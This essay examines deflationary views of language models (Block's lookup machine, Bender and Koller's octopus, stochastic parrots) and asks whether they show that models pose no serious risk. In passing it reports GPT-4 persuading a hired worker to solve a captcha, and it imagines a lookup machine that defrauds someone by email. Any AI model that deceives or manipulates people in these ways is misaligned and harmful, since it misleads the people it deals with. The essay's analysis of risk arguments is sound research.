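# What lookup-table and stochastic-parrot views of language models predict for AI risk

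## Language models and the charge that they only retrieve or repeat

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Large language models power the chatbots that people use to look things up, draft letters and write software. Some researchers credit these models with knowledge and reasoning much like a person's. Others take a deflationary view, which here means any view that a model's knowledge, reasoning, goals or values are less than they seem. They might hold that the model looks up stored text, reshuffles text it has seen, or imitates writing without any link to what the writing means.

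The dispute matters outside philosophy because people often predict from it that a system that only repeats what humans have written can't do anything very dangerous. Judging that prediction requires knowing something about how the models work and what the best-known sceptics actually argued.

### From predicting text to taking actions

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

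P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given the text "To be or not to", a trained model will probably rate "be" highest as the next word (an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The software adds "be" to the end, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats the step, which is also how it produces a whole essay.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations that depend on numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next in a document, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Whatever the model retains from the text is stored in the weights, and nobody enters facts or replies by hand.

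Developers do this first on trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but can't reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation. Developers then make the model useful through post-training, in which they train it on sample requests with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers. For mathematics and programming they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a numerical reward when a program confirms that its answer works, such as a correct sum or code that runs.

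Post-training matters to the dispute because a common sceptical argument leaves it out. The argument, which Millière and Buckner call a "redescription fallacy" in their 2026 survey, is that because developers pretrain a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it can't reason. But later training optimises the model for other things. The argument also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, but that explains little about what a chess player is doing. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't establish that models reason, and finding out whether they do requires examining the trained model.

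Reasoning models get extra training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without the extra training answered "sugar cube" and then gave a strained justification for each line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. A reasoning model still works by predicting the next token, but each step it writes becomes part of the text it predicts from, so it can work on a problem in stages.

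A scaffolded agent is a language model that developers have surrounded with software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The software treats parts of the model's text as commands and carries them out, so the tokens the model predicts can send an email or delete a file. The software then adds the results to the text and the model continues from there, repeating the loop until the task is complete or something stops it.

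### Block's machine

The suspicion that a machine might converse well without being intelligent is much older than language models. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if a human judge can't tell it from a person in typed conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against a refined version of this idea, which holds that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

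Block argued that because a person can type only finitely many things in an hour, the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is also finite. A clever team with enough funding could in principle list every conversation in which at least one party's half makes sense. Block suggested that they write that half as his Aunt Bertha would. The team then loads the list onto a machine. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the hour.

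Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. It replies sensibly to everything, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any pun it prints is one that a programmer thought of earlier. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

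He was careful about how far this went. Martians with quite different mental machinery could still be intelligent, in Block's view, and so could a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, whoever built it. Nor did his argument need anyone to be able to build Blockhead. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences to a conversation:

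(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

That is more conversations than there are particles in the universe. He replied that logical possibility was enough, since he was disputing a claim about the concept of intelligence.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to the argument, traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. For questions of risk, though, the notable point is Block's initial stipulation that his machine replies as sensibly as an intelligent person would. Denying that the machine is intelligent changes who gets credit for the conversation but doesn't change what is said, so if an interrogator asked Blockhead for a plan and the list contained a good one, the plan would work.

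In their 2024 paper, Millière and Buckner suggest treating a language model's resemblance to Blockhead as a null hypothesis, to be ruled out before considering more interesting explanations. They conclude that models are more than Blockheads, though the suspicion has a real basis. The training text covers a good part of the internet, models memorise some of it, and a model that has seen an exam question with its answer can reproduce the answer without solving the question. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and have a bounded capacity to memorise. Also, no computer can hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so when a model replies sensibly to a sentence that nobody has typed before, it can't be doing so by searching a complete list.

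### The octopus on the cable

A sceptic can grant all of that and still hold that the model does not understand what it says. The best-known argument for this comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They objected that their colleagues were describing models as "understanding" language without being clear about what the word meant.

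They offered a definition. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Someone who calls out "Open the window!" has an intent that concerns an actual window. Understanding the sentence means getting from e to i. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text has no way to learn this pairing, because its training data contains expressions but no intents. More text doesn't help, because it only adds expressions.

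They make the same point with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict very accurately how B will respond to A. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

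This works for a while because small talk mostly requires coherent replies, which O can supply. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that B tends to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" and sends that. A accepts the reply because A supplies the meaning. But when a bear attacks and A, who has some sticks, begs for advice on making a weapon, O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it returned "You're not going to get away with this!"

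Block denied that Blockhead was intelligent even though it never fails the Turing test. Bender and Koller's octopus does fail, and they predict that any system that learns only from form will also fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their claim is about behaviour as well as meaning, so evidence about what models can do is relevant to it.

The claim is also narrower than its fame suggests. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system that learns only by predicting strings, and they accept that other kinds of data could teach some meaning. One of their examples is a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and then asked to execute a program. They argue that it would have no way to know how, since it has seen code but never what code does. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs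 with expected outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret those tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the text and what it is about. A present-day model that has also been rewarded for writing code that runs doesn't fit their definition neatly. A defender might answer that such rewards teach the model about code but not about physical objects such as coconuts, and the 2020 argument doesn't settle whether that answer is right.

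### The parrot

A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) turned from what models learn to how readers interpret their output. Their example was a series of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, including a detailed biography of its leader, which GPT-3 had produced from a short prompt. They argued that such text seems coherent because people interpret writing by imagining its author and what that author wanted to convey, even when there is no author. They described the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how those forms combine and not by meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning that it involves chance.

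"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" warned about building ever larger language models. Bender and colleagues described dangers including energy use, bias, and large amounts of plausible text that no one is accountable for. The parrot comparison was part of that warning, because readers can come to harm when they mistake a model's output for someone's considered statement.

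People soon began using the phrase on its own to dismiss the models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied in a tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Josh Tyson records the tweet in *LLM? More Like "Limited" Language Model*, along with Bender's opinion that Altman had missed the point. By the time Bender debated the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck in public at the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, "parrots" had become a name for one side of the argument. ("Sparks" came from a 2023 paper, with Bubeck as lead author, about "sparks" of artificial general intelligence.) Millière and Buckner's survey lists the 2021 paper among the sources of the view that models' abilities come from memorisation and shallow pattern matching, although the parrot passage is mainly about the absence of meaning and intent. Salvaggio (2026), in a close reading of the passage, calls the parrot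 "an increasingly contested analogy". In the same year, Bender wrote an update on Medium, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*.

### Three inferences about risk

People who dismiss worries about AI on the grounds that models only retrieve or repeat tend to draw one of three conclusions. One is that models can't supply new hazardous knowledge. If a model only gives back what people have already written, someone planning an attack learns nothing from it that a library or a search engine wouldn't provide. Bender and colleagues come close to this in one passage, where they imagine users asking a model for "dangerous knowledge" (their example is tax avoidance advice). They say the answer wouldn't be credible but would give the user clues about what the training data contain, which would help with further searches.

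The 2021 claim was about communicative intent, or what a speaker is trying to get across. Some people also extend it to conclude that a text predictor has no goals, so it won't deceive its developers, resist being switched off or try to gain power. Whether a system can steer events towards an outcome is a separate question, particularly once scaffolding turns its text into actions.

The third conclusion is that language models will never reach general intelligence, because a system that recombines its training text cannot get far beyond that text. If so, scenarios in which machines outthink the people in charge of them will not happen with this technology. The original arguments support this conclusion more strongly than the other two, since Bender and Koller expected a system that learns from form alone to ultimately fall short of human language use, however much text it had.

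## Four deflationary claims and how they differ

People who call a language model a parrot can have quite different things in mind. Even the description that Bender and colleagues gave combines two ideas, the stitching together of familiar text and the absence of meaning, and someone could accept either without the other. It helps to separate four claims:

- Storage claim: a model answers by looking up stored text, as a lookup table does.
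- Interpolation claim: a model recombines training examples and is reliable only on tasks close to them.
- Meaning claim: a model's text has no link to meaning or communicative intent.
- Mirroring claim: a model's apparent goals and values only reflect people and characters in its training text.

### Why the table would not fit

Few researchers defend the storage claim literally, but something close to it appears in official guidance. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites AI policies in which the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warn authors that a model may reproduce long passages from existing sources. Lin agrees that this happens, but objects that such wording encourages people to picture a lookup table and overlook more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrase.

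If the storage claim were true, a model could hand over anything in its table, including dangerous text, and nothing else. Some arithmetic shows why a complete table is impossible. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's. The number of possible sequences of 20 tokens, roughly one longish sentence, is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per sequence can't exist.

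Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that nobody would type, so it is fairer to the storage claim to use Block's figure of 10¹⁵ sensible twenty-word sentences. A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion different runs of twenty words, so it could include at most 1.5% of those sentences. Prompts are often much longer than a sentence, and each added sentence multiplies the possibilities.

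The model can't store the whole corpus either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can hold. They first needed to separate memorising a text from being able to predict it for other reasons. A model that can do arithmetic will give the right value of 2¹⁰⁰ whether or not that sum was in its training data. So they defined the memorisation of a text x as

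H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, model)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x. The reference is a second model that captures the general patterns of the language. The difference is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what those patterns already save.

To find the maximum, they trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised rose with dataset size and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (roughly, one of the network's weights). Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

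Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

That is one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes almost 16 bits. Even if compression that exploits the regularities of language cut this to 3 bits, the model could hold less than a thousandth of its training text.

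This calculation extrapolates a long way, since the largest model in the paper's table of capacity measurements has about 7 million parameters. Capacity also depends on what a model is memorising. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the 3.6-bit figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), an experiment with random labels gave about 0.8 bits. Whichever figure is used, the 8-billion-parameter model is too small to be a lookup table of its training corpus. It is about 32 gigabytes on disk, and even if every bit of that file held compressed text at 3 bits per token, it would contain less than 1% of the corpus.

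A model can recall particular passages perfectly even if the average is low. Models reproduce some of their training text word for word, especially boilerplate and famous passages, and researchers have extracted personal information this way. But Lin describes most output as a recombination of patterns learned from many sources.

Even if the model is a compressed table, good compression tends to replace entries with rules. The shortest way to store a million sums is to store a method of addition, which also answers sums that were never in the table. Morris and colleagues observed something similar in models trained on real text. The models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they began to learn reusable patterns.

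### Recombining what is nearby

Novel text is weak evidence of ability, though, since shuffling a newspaper also produces sentences nobody has written. The interpolation claim is consistent with models producing new text and concerns how far from their training data they remain reliable.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) defends a view close to this one. He calls what models do "approximate retrieval" and distinguishes it from retrieval from a database, so his view differs from the storage claim. A database returns the record that matches a query, whereas a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing and matching, and isn't guaranteed to reproduce even a complete answer it has seen. Kambhampati attributes both the models' apparent creativity and their made-up facts to this process.

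Kambhampati's group tested the idea with planning problems, including Blocks World, where the task is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocks World problems. The researchers then disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic the same. GPT-4's performance fell sharply, although ordinary planning software can still solve the disguised problems. Kambhampati concluded that GPT-4 had been relying on resemblance to familiar text. He joked that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, people could stop it by giving it a simple planning problem. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is now more useful as an example of how to test the claim than as a guide to what current models can do.

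Under the interpolation claim, a model can still do a lot. Kambhampati thinks models are very good at suggesting candidate solutions, and proposes pairing them with a separate program that checks each suggestion and sends back criticism. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes solutions and an automatic evaluator scores them. On 67 mathematics problems, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. A model that only recombines could therefore help produce new results, provided that something else can recognise a good recombination.

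In statistics, interpolation means making predictions for cases similar enough to the training examples, and extrapolation means making them where the training data offer little or no support. A straight line fitted to the heights of children aged two to ten gives a sensible height for a child of seven and a half, but at age forty it gives a height far greater than any adult's.

Age is a single number, so anyone can see that seven and a half is inside the range and forty is outside it. Closeness is much harder to define for text. The disguised Blocks World problems have the same structure as the originals but very different wording. In the old riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, changing the feathers to two kilograms barely alters the wording but changes the answer. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems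 can still fail on variations of such trick questions. The same question can count as interpolation or extrapolation, depending on whether closeness is judged by wording or structure. The training corpora are also so large that it's difficult to establish what a model was trained on.

Researchers can partly avoid this by controlling the training data. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, models trained only on sentences in which the subject was right next to its verb still made the two agree when many words separated them. Other experiments used artificial datasets that withheld particular combinations from training. Standard models did almost perfectly when a known word appeared in a new place within a familiar structure, but failed almost completely when the structure itself was new, such as when phrases were nested more deeply than in training. That failure looked like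 good evidence for the interpolation claim, but later researchers traced part of it to quirks in how the test encoded its answers. The same kind of model improved significantly once they removed them.

So the interpolation claim describes a real pattern of failure, but the range over which a model is reliable varies from task to task, and a test can make that range look narrower than it is.

### Looking inside the network

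A different approach is to look at what a network computes on the way to its answer. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Millière and Buckner recount that later researchers applied simple classifiers called probes to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. With these probes, the researchers could determine what was on each square of the board.

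A probe only shows that the information is present, and the model might not use it. So the researchers altered the activations to "flip" a square, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model then predicted a move that was legal on the altered board. This is hard to explain if the model looks up lists of moves, because a table would have returned the same answer for the same list.

Further work suggests that Othello-GPT has no single compact method for working out the board. It appears to have learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow, sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that it looks ahead through possible moves to find a winning line, though Millière and Buckner mention a chess model that does look several moves ahead. A bag of heuristics is much more than a stored list, but a defender of the interpolation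 claim would expect roughly this, since such rules could break down in unusual positions.

The strongest example of a general method that Millière and Buckner discuss is a model trained on short computer programs. A program might set a to 7, b to a, and c to b, and the model then has to give the value of c by following the chain back to 7. Researchers found that the model had learned to do this in steps, using its internal space as a kind of memory for storing and retrieving values. The method worked whatever the variable names and values were. The model relied on shallow shortcuts early in training and developed the general method later.

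These are small models trained on formal tasks, and the evidence about models trained on ordinary text is less clear-cut. Millière and Buckner cite a study of syllogisms, which are short logical arguments with two premises and a conclusion. It found a general mechanism for solving them, but what a model had learned about the world could override that mechanism when the logical answer was hard to believe. People make the same kind of mistake, so the finding shows only that models don't always follow a general method, not that they lack one.

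### The sceptic's best reply

Othello-GPT also illustrates the redescription fallacy, which is to treat a model's training objective as a full description of what the model does. Its developers trained it only to predict moves, but it acquired a representation of the board, which no one could have inferred from the training objective alone.

Some arguments from how a model is built are sound. Millière and Buckner note that mathematicians can prove limits on what the transformer, the standard design for language models, can compute under given conditions. The conditions matter, because a model that writes out intermediate steps can solve some problems that it can't solve in a single pass through the network. Surprising abilities may also have ordinary explanations. If a model's training text included thousands of chess games, its ability to suggest plausible moves isn't very mysterious.

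*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the best reply to the charge of fallacy. Shanahan accepts that training might produce complex internal mechanisms that no one designed, but argues that the model on its own would still have no access to an external reality against which to check its words. If it completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", he argues, knowing which word is likely to come next isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. A model can also complete "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", and it makes no sense to say that it knows that twinkle twinkle little.

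This reply avoids the fallacy because it doesn't infer what happens inside the network from the training objective. For the same reason, it implies very little about what a model can do. Shanahan compares the model to an encyclopedia, which doesn't know anything but can still contain accurate information. Although he doubts that the model has beliefs, he remarks that a sufficiently good predictor of text could handle a great many tasks that demand intelligence in humans.

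Shanahan also limits his argument to the model on its own and to simple chatbots built around it. He allows that a larger system might meet the standard if it could engage with the world. A scaffolded agent that runs code and reads the error messages has at least one external check on what it writes. In a footnote, he argues that fine-tuning still leaves a model of how people use words, "albeit one that has been slightly perturbed". That was a reasonable description in early 2023, but it's harder to defend for reasoning models, whose developers reward them for answers that a program has checked.

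### What the meaning claim leaves open

Bender and Koller defend the meaning claim with their octopus argument. Bender and colleagues went further in 2021 and denied that a model's text is grounded in "any model of the world" or of the reader's state of mind. Researchers can use probes to investigate whether a network contains a model of something. Othello-GPT represents the game board internally, which shows that prediction alone can produce a representation of the situation behind the text. But a board game with fixed rules is much simpler than the real world, and it's still controversial whether ordinary language models represent the real world in a similar way.

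Philosophers have also questioned whether text needs an author's intent to be meaningful. Millière and Buckner set out two main replies. According to the first, a word refers to a thing because a chain of use connects them. Most people who say "Aristotle" can refer to him while knowing hardly anything about him, and a model that learns the name from human writing might join the same chain. Critics object that a speaker must intend to use the name as others do. According to the second reply, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and ideas. A concept such as "justice" has no object to point to, but text contains plenty of evidence about how people connect it with other concepts. Critics doubt that patterns in text amount to the right kind of relation.

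Given these replies, one can accept half of the meaning claim. Someone might hold that a model has no intentions but that its sentences are still meaningful, and often true, because the words inherited their meaning from people.

### Whose goals are they?

The mirroring claim is about character and motive. Part of the case for it comes from Shanahan's description of building a chatbot from a model that only continues text. The developer puts a short hidden script before the user's question. The script introduces a conversation between a human user and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and gives a couple of sample exchanges. The training text includes many plays and film scripts, so the model continues the scene by writing BOT's next line. BOT is helpful because the script calls for a helpful character. Shanahan later developed this idea under the name "role play".

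Bender and colleagues hold something close to the mirroring claim about values, arguing that models absorb the worldviews and prejudices most common in their training data. They also cite researchers who got GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and warn that extremists could fill recruitment forums with such text. Lin describes models as simulators of discourse and advises against using words such as "desire" for them unless the speaker specifies what role the desire plays in the system.

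On the mirroring claim, a model can imitate anyone in its training text, including liars and people who want power, but the motives aren't the model's own. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to argue that a model only mirrors its text, because a reward for code that passes its tests doesn't come from a person or character in that text.

### Holding one claim without the others

Each claim can be true of a system when others are false. Interpolation is true of the line fitted to children's heights, but storage is false. The line consists of two numbers and contains none of the original measurements, yet it's reliable only near them. The reverse is true of Blockhead. It looks everything up, but its list covers every sensible conversation of the permitted length, so it is never too far from its examples.

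The planning software in Kambhampati's test follows general rules and still works when names are disguised, so neither storage nor interpolation describes it. The meaning claim is true of it, though, because it doesn't mean anything by its plans. By contrast, a tourist who reads "Where is the station?" from a phrasebook is using stored text but means the question, because the tourist wants to find the station.

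An actor improvising a murderer understands the language and invents new lines, but the murderous intentions belong to the character. Mirroring is true of the actor, and the other three claims are false. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games, has nothing to communicate, but it steers towards winning, and it can't have learned that by reflecting people in its data.

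Some researchers accept one claim while rejecting another. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of earlier language models but no longer fits reasoning models, which can test possible solutions in writing and learn from their own intermediate steps. They still deny that these models understand concepts as people do. They argue that a model's speech can be fundamentally different from human speech without being fundamentally worse, and that people who see the models as parrots may underestimate them and become more vulnerable to the risks of using them.

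## How a claim about mechanism becomes a claim about danger

The four claims describe how a language model works, and none of them mentions harm. Anyone who uses one of them to predict that models are safe has to add something about what the harm would require. People often leave that step out. With the missing parts written in, the argument runs:

1. The model only does R, where R might be looking up text, recombining it, or predicting words without meaning them.
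2. Causing harm H requires capacity X.
3. A system that only does R cannot have X.
4. So the model cannot cause H.

If the first three lines are true, the fourth must be true. Premise 1 is the deflationary view. Premises 2 and 3 are bridging premises, which link a claim about how a model works to a claim about what harm it can do. Most of the public debate is about premise 1, but someone can accept it and still reject the conclusion, because either bridging premise might be false. Finding a false premise removes one reason for thinking that the model can't cause the harm, but it doesn't prove that the model can.

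A term such as "planning" can easily change its meaning partway through the argument. A complicated attack does need planning in the sense of a series of steps that works, but what a parrot can't do is plan in the sense of understanding the steps and wanting the result. Both premises sound right, but the argument only works if "planning" means the same thing in both.

### Two published versions

A good example is *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023), an essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith. He was answering people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity. Smith's first premise was that language models just talk, and only when told to. He compared them to the gag in which a fake hand pokes out of a sleeve. People who have a good conversation with a chatbot assume it has the rest of human intelligence, just as people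 who see the hand assume there is an arm.

Smith then listed ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, killer robots and mass suicide, and asked how a chatbot could cause each one. He argued that missiles and robots don't act on paragraphs of text unless someone foolishly builds them to, and that instructions for a weapon would have to come from books or websites that a determined person could find anyway. The second argument is about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond existing tools. He granted that a chatbot might conceivably talk people into a catastrophe, but replied that cults and despots already do that, so any weapon a persuasive chatbot could set off was already insecure.

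Smith named a separate X for each harm, so each can be checked separately. Some depend on the products of 2023 and not on text prediction. He wrote that models can't use a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". Developers have since built scaffolded agents, which use software tools on a person's behalf. Smith had conceded that engineers might remove the limits he described and that "some sort of autonomous multi-functional AI" might be able to destroy humanity. His argument is much stronger for a chatbot in a text window than for an agent with access to a bank account.

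Even a system confined to a text window can affect the world through its readers. Häggström (2023) pointed out in *AI risk as a global environmental problem* that humans are an excellent alternative to robots for an AI that can manipulate them. In a test he gave as one example, GPT-4 got past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by persuading a hired worker to solve it. He also quoted a preliminary evaluation's finding that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. Smith's remark about cults amounts to a claim that the catastrophe would happen anyway, which doesn't rule out a model causing it through persuasion.

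The second example comes from academic research. In a 2024 press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, the University of Bath announced that language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". The release was about a study with the Technical University of Darmstadt, in which researchers ran thousands of experiments on tasks that were new to the models. They concluded that the models succeeded through memory, fluency and in-context learning, which is the ability to complete a task by following examples in the prompt. They found no sign that complex reasoning had emerged by itself. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author, said it would be premature to regulate on the basis of existential threats, though he wanted action on fake news and fraud.

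The step from mechanism to danger assumes that an existential threat requires skills that a model picks up without instruction. Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, explained that a system that needs explicit instructions lacks autonomy. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a model will do something nobody asked for, but it does little to address the risk that a person will ask for something terrible. The argument is also harder to apply to a scaffolded agent, which can take one broad instruction from a user and write more specific ones for itself. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

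The press release also included a forecast that larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. OpenAI released o1, which Kempt and Lavie count as the first reasoning model, the same year. So even if the study's findings were correct for the models it tested, premise 1 needed rechecking within months.

### Connecting Blockhead to the world

Blockhead is useful for testing bridging premises because Block specified both how it works and how it behaves. Suppose the programmers fill its list with the replies of a skilled con artist instead of Aunt Bertha's, and someone connects the machine to an email account. When a victim writes back with doubts, the machine looks up what the con artist would have said and sends it, and the victim transfers the money.

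The machine only looks up text, so premise 1 is true, yet the harm occurs. If X is intelligence, Blockhead doesn't have it, and the fraud evidently didn't require it. If X is the ability to write convincing replies, the fraud did require it, but a lookup machine evidently has it. Either way, one of the bridging premises is false.

A defender might say that the programmers are the real culprits, since all the cleverness is theirs, and they do seem to be the ones to blame. But Block noted that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, not programmers, had produced it. It would still send the same emails, and the victim would lose the same amount of money.

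Block didn't think that his argument was limited to typed conversation either. He imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on grids of black and white dots. If a grid has n cells and the Martian sees k frames, the number of possible sequences is

(2ⁿ)ᵏ = 2ⁿᵏ

That number is enormous but finite, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence. Block concluded that a robot working from such a list could act as intelligently as a person in every situation while having no intelligence at all. It could therefore also pick a lock or mix chemicals as well as a person. (Chess programs do this on a small scale with endgame tables, which give perfect play by lookup when few pieces remain.)

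Blockhead has some limits that would matter to a victim. If its list covers only an hour of conversation, it can't keep up a fraud that takes a month. If the programmers finished the list last year, it can't discuss this week's news until they update it. These are limits on what the machine can do, and they would protect the victim just as well if a human con artist had them. We can't predict harm from a claim that concerns only the inner mechanism and allows any behaviour.

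Häggström recommends a related check, which is to ask whether an argument against machine intelligence would also count against humans. The objection that a language model only multiplies big matrices fails this check, because brain cells only exchange electrical and chemical signals, yet people start wars. The check works well against the idea that nothing made of such simple parts could be dangerous, but less well against the interpolation claim. Humans also do worse on unfamiliar tasks, though a sceptic can hold that models do much worse, and that difference could affect what harm they cause.

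### What each claim rules out

The table applies this test to the four claims. The last column gives the bridging premise needed to get from each claim to the conclusion that a model can't cause some serious harm.

| Claim | What it forbids | What it permits | Bridging premise it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Any text that isn't in the store | Handing over any dangerous text that is in the store | The harm requires text that nobody has written yet |
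| Interpolation | Reliable work on tasks far from the training examples | Skilled work close to the examples, and occasional success further away | The harm requires reliable work on unfamiliar tasks |
| Meaning | Communicative intent, and any grasp of what words refer to | Any text at all, including text that is accurate or persuasive | The harm requires a system that means what it writes |
| Mirroring | Motives that don't come from people or characters in the training text | Acting like any of those people, including liars and criminals | The harm requires motives of the model's own |

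The storage claim would limit a model's behaviour most strictly, but a language model is far too small to be a lookup table of its training text. The interpolation claim is more useful to a forecaster because it also limits behaviour and could well be true of many systems. But its bridging premise fails for crimes that require only familiar skills, such as faking a convincing letter from a bank.

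The claim about meaning doesn't by itself rule out any sentence a model might produce. Bender and Koller also predicted that systems trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and that prediction does limit how such systems can behave. The parrot metaphor sets no such limit, though *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some readers mistakenly take it to mean that AI systems have no capacities or learned internal structure.

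The stochastic-parrot view can be stated in a form that rules out some model behaviour. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) defined a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", according to which surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. They then described invented languages whose rules go against the usual patterns of text, and asked models to use these languages without any examples. If the hypothesis were true, the models should have drifted back towards ordinary text. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five model set-ups. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

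The models varied a lot, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced what they wrote. Zimmerman and colleagues don't take the results as evidence of humanlike understanding. But the results count against a risk argument whose premise 1 is that models can't follow an instruction unless the answer resembles common text. They don't count against someone who claims only that the models lack communicative intent, because that claim doesn't predict failure.

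Block's paper describes a second machine that tests the mirroring claim better than Blockhead does. He imagined a robot whose computer holds a complete psychological theory of a particular person. The computer works out what that person would do in each situation, and the robot does it. Block doubted that the robot would have any thoughts or feelings of its own. But if the person is an arsonist, the robot will set fires whether or not it has any. So the claim that a model merely imitates someone is reassuring only when combined with a claim about whom it imitates, and when.

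In some cases, lacking X might make a model more dangerous. Kempt and Lavie argue that if a model without common sense forms plans and carries them out in the real world, a plan can get out of control without any hidden agenda, because the model pursues its task at the expense of everything else. A deliberate takeover might require the model to have its own motives, as stated in Premise 2, but an accident doesn't.

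### Mechanism as evidence

The best reply to all this is that nobody can build Blockhead. A real machine has limited memory, and how it works within that limit affects where it fails. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore make a reasonable guess about how the machine will do on untried tasks.

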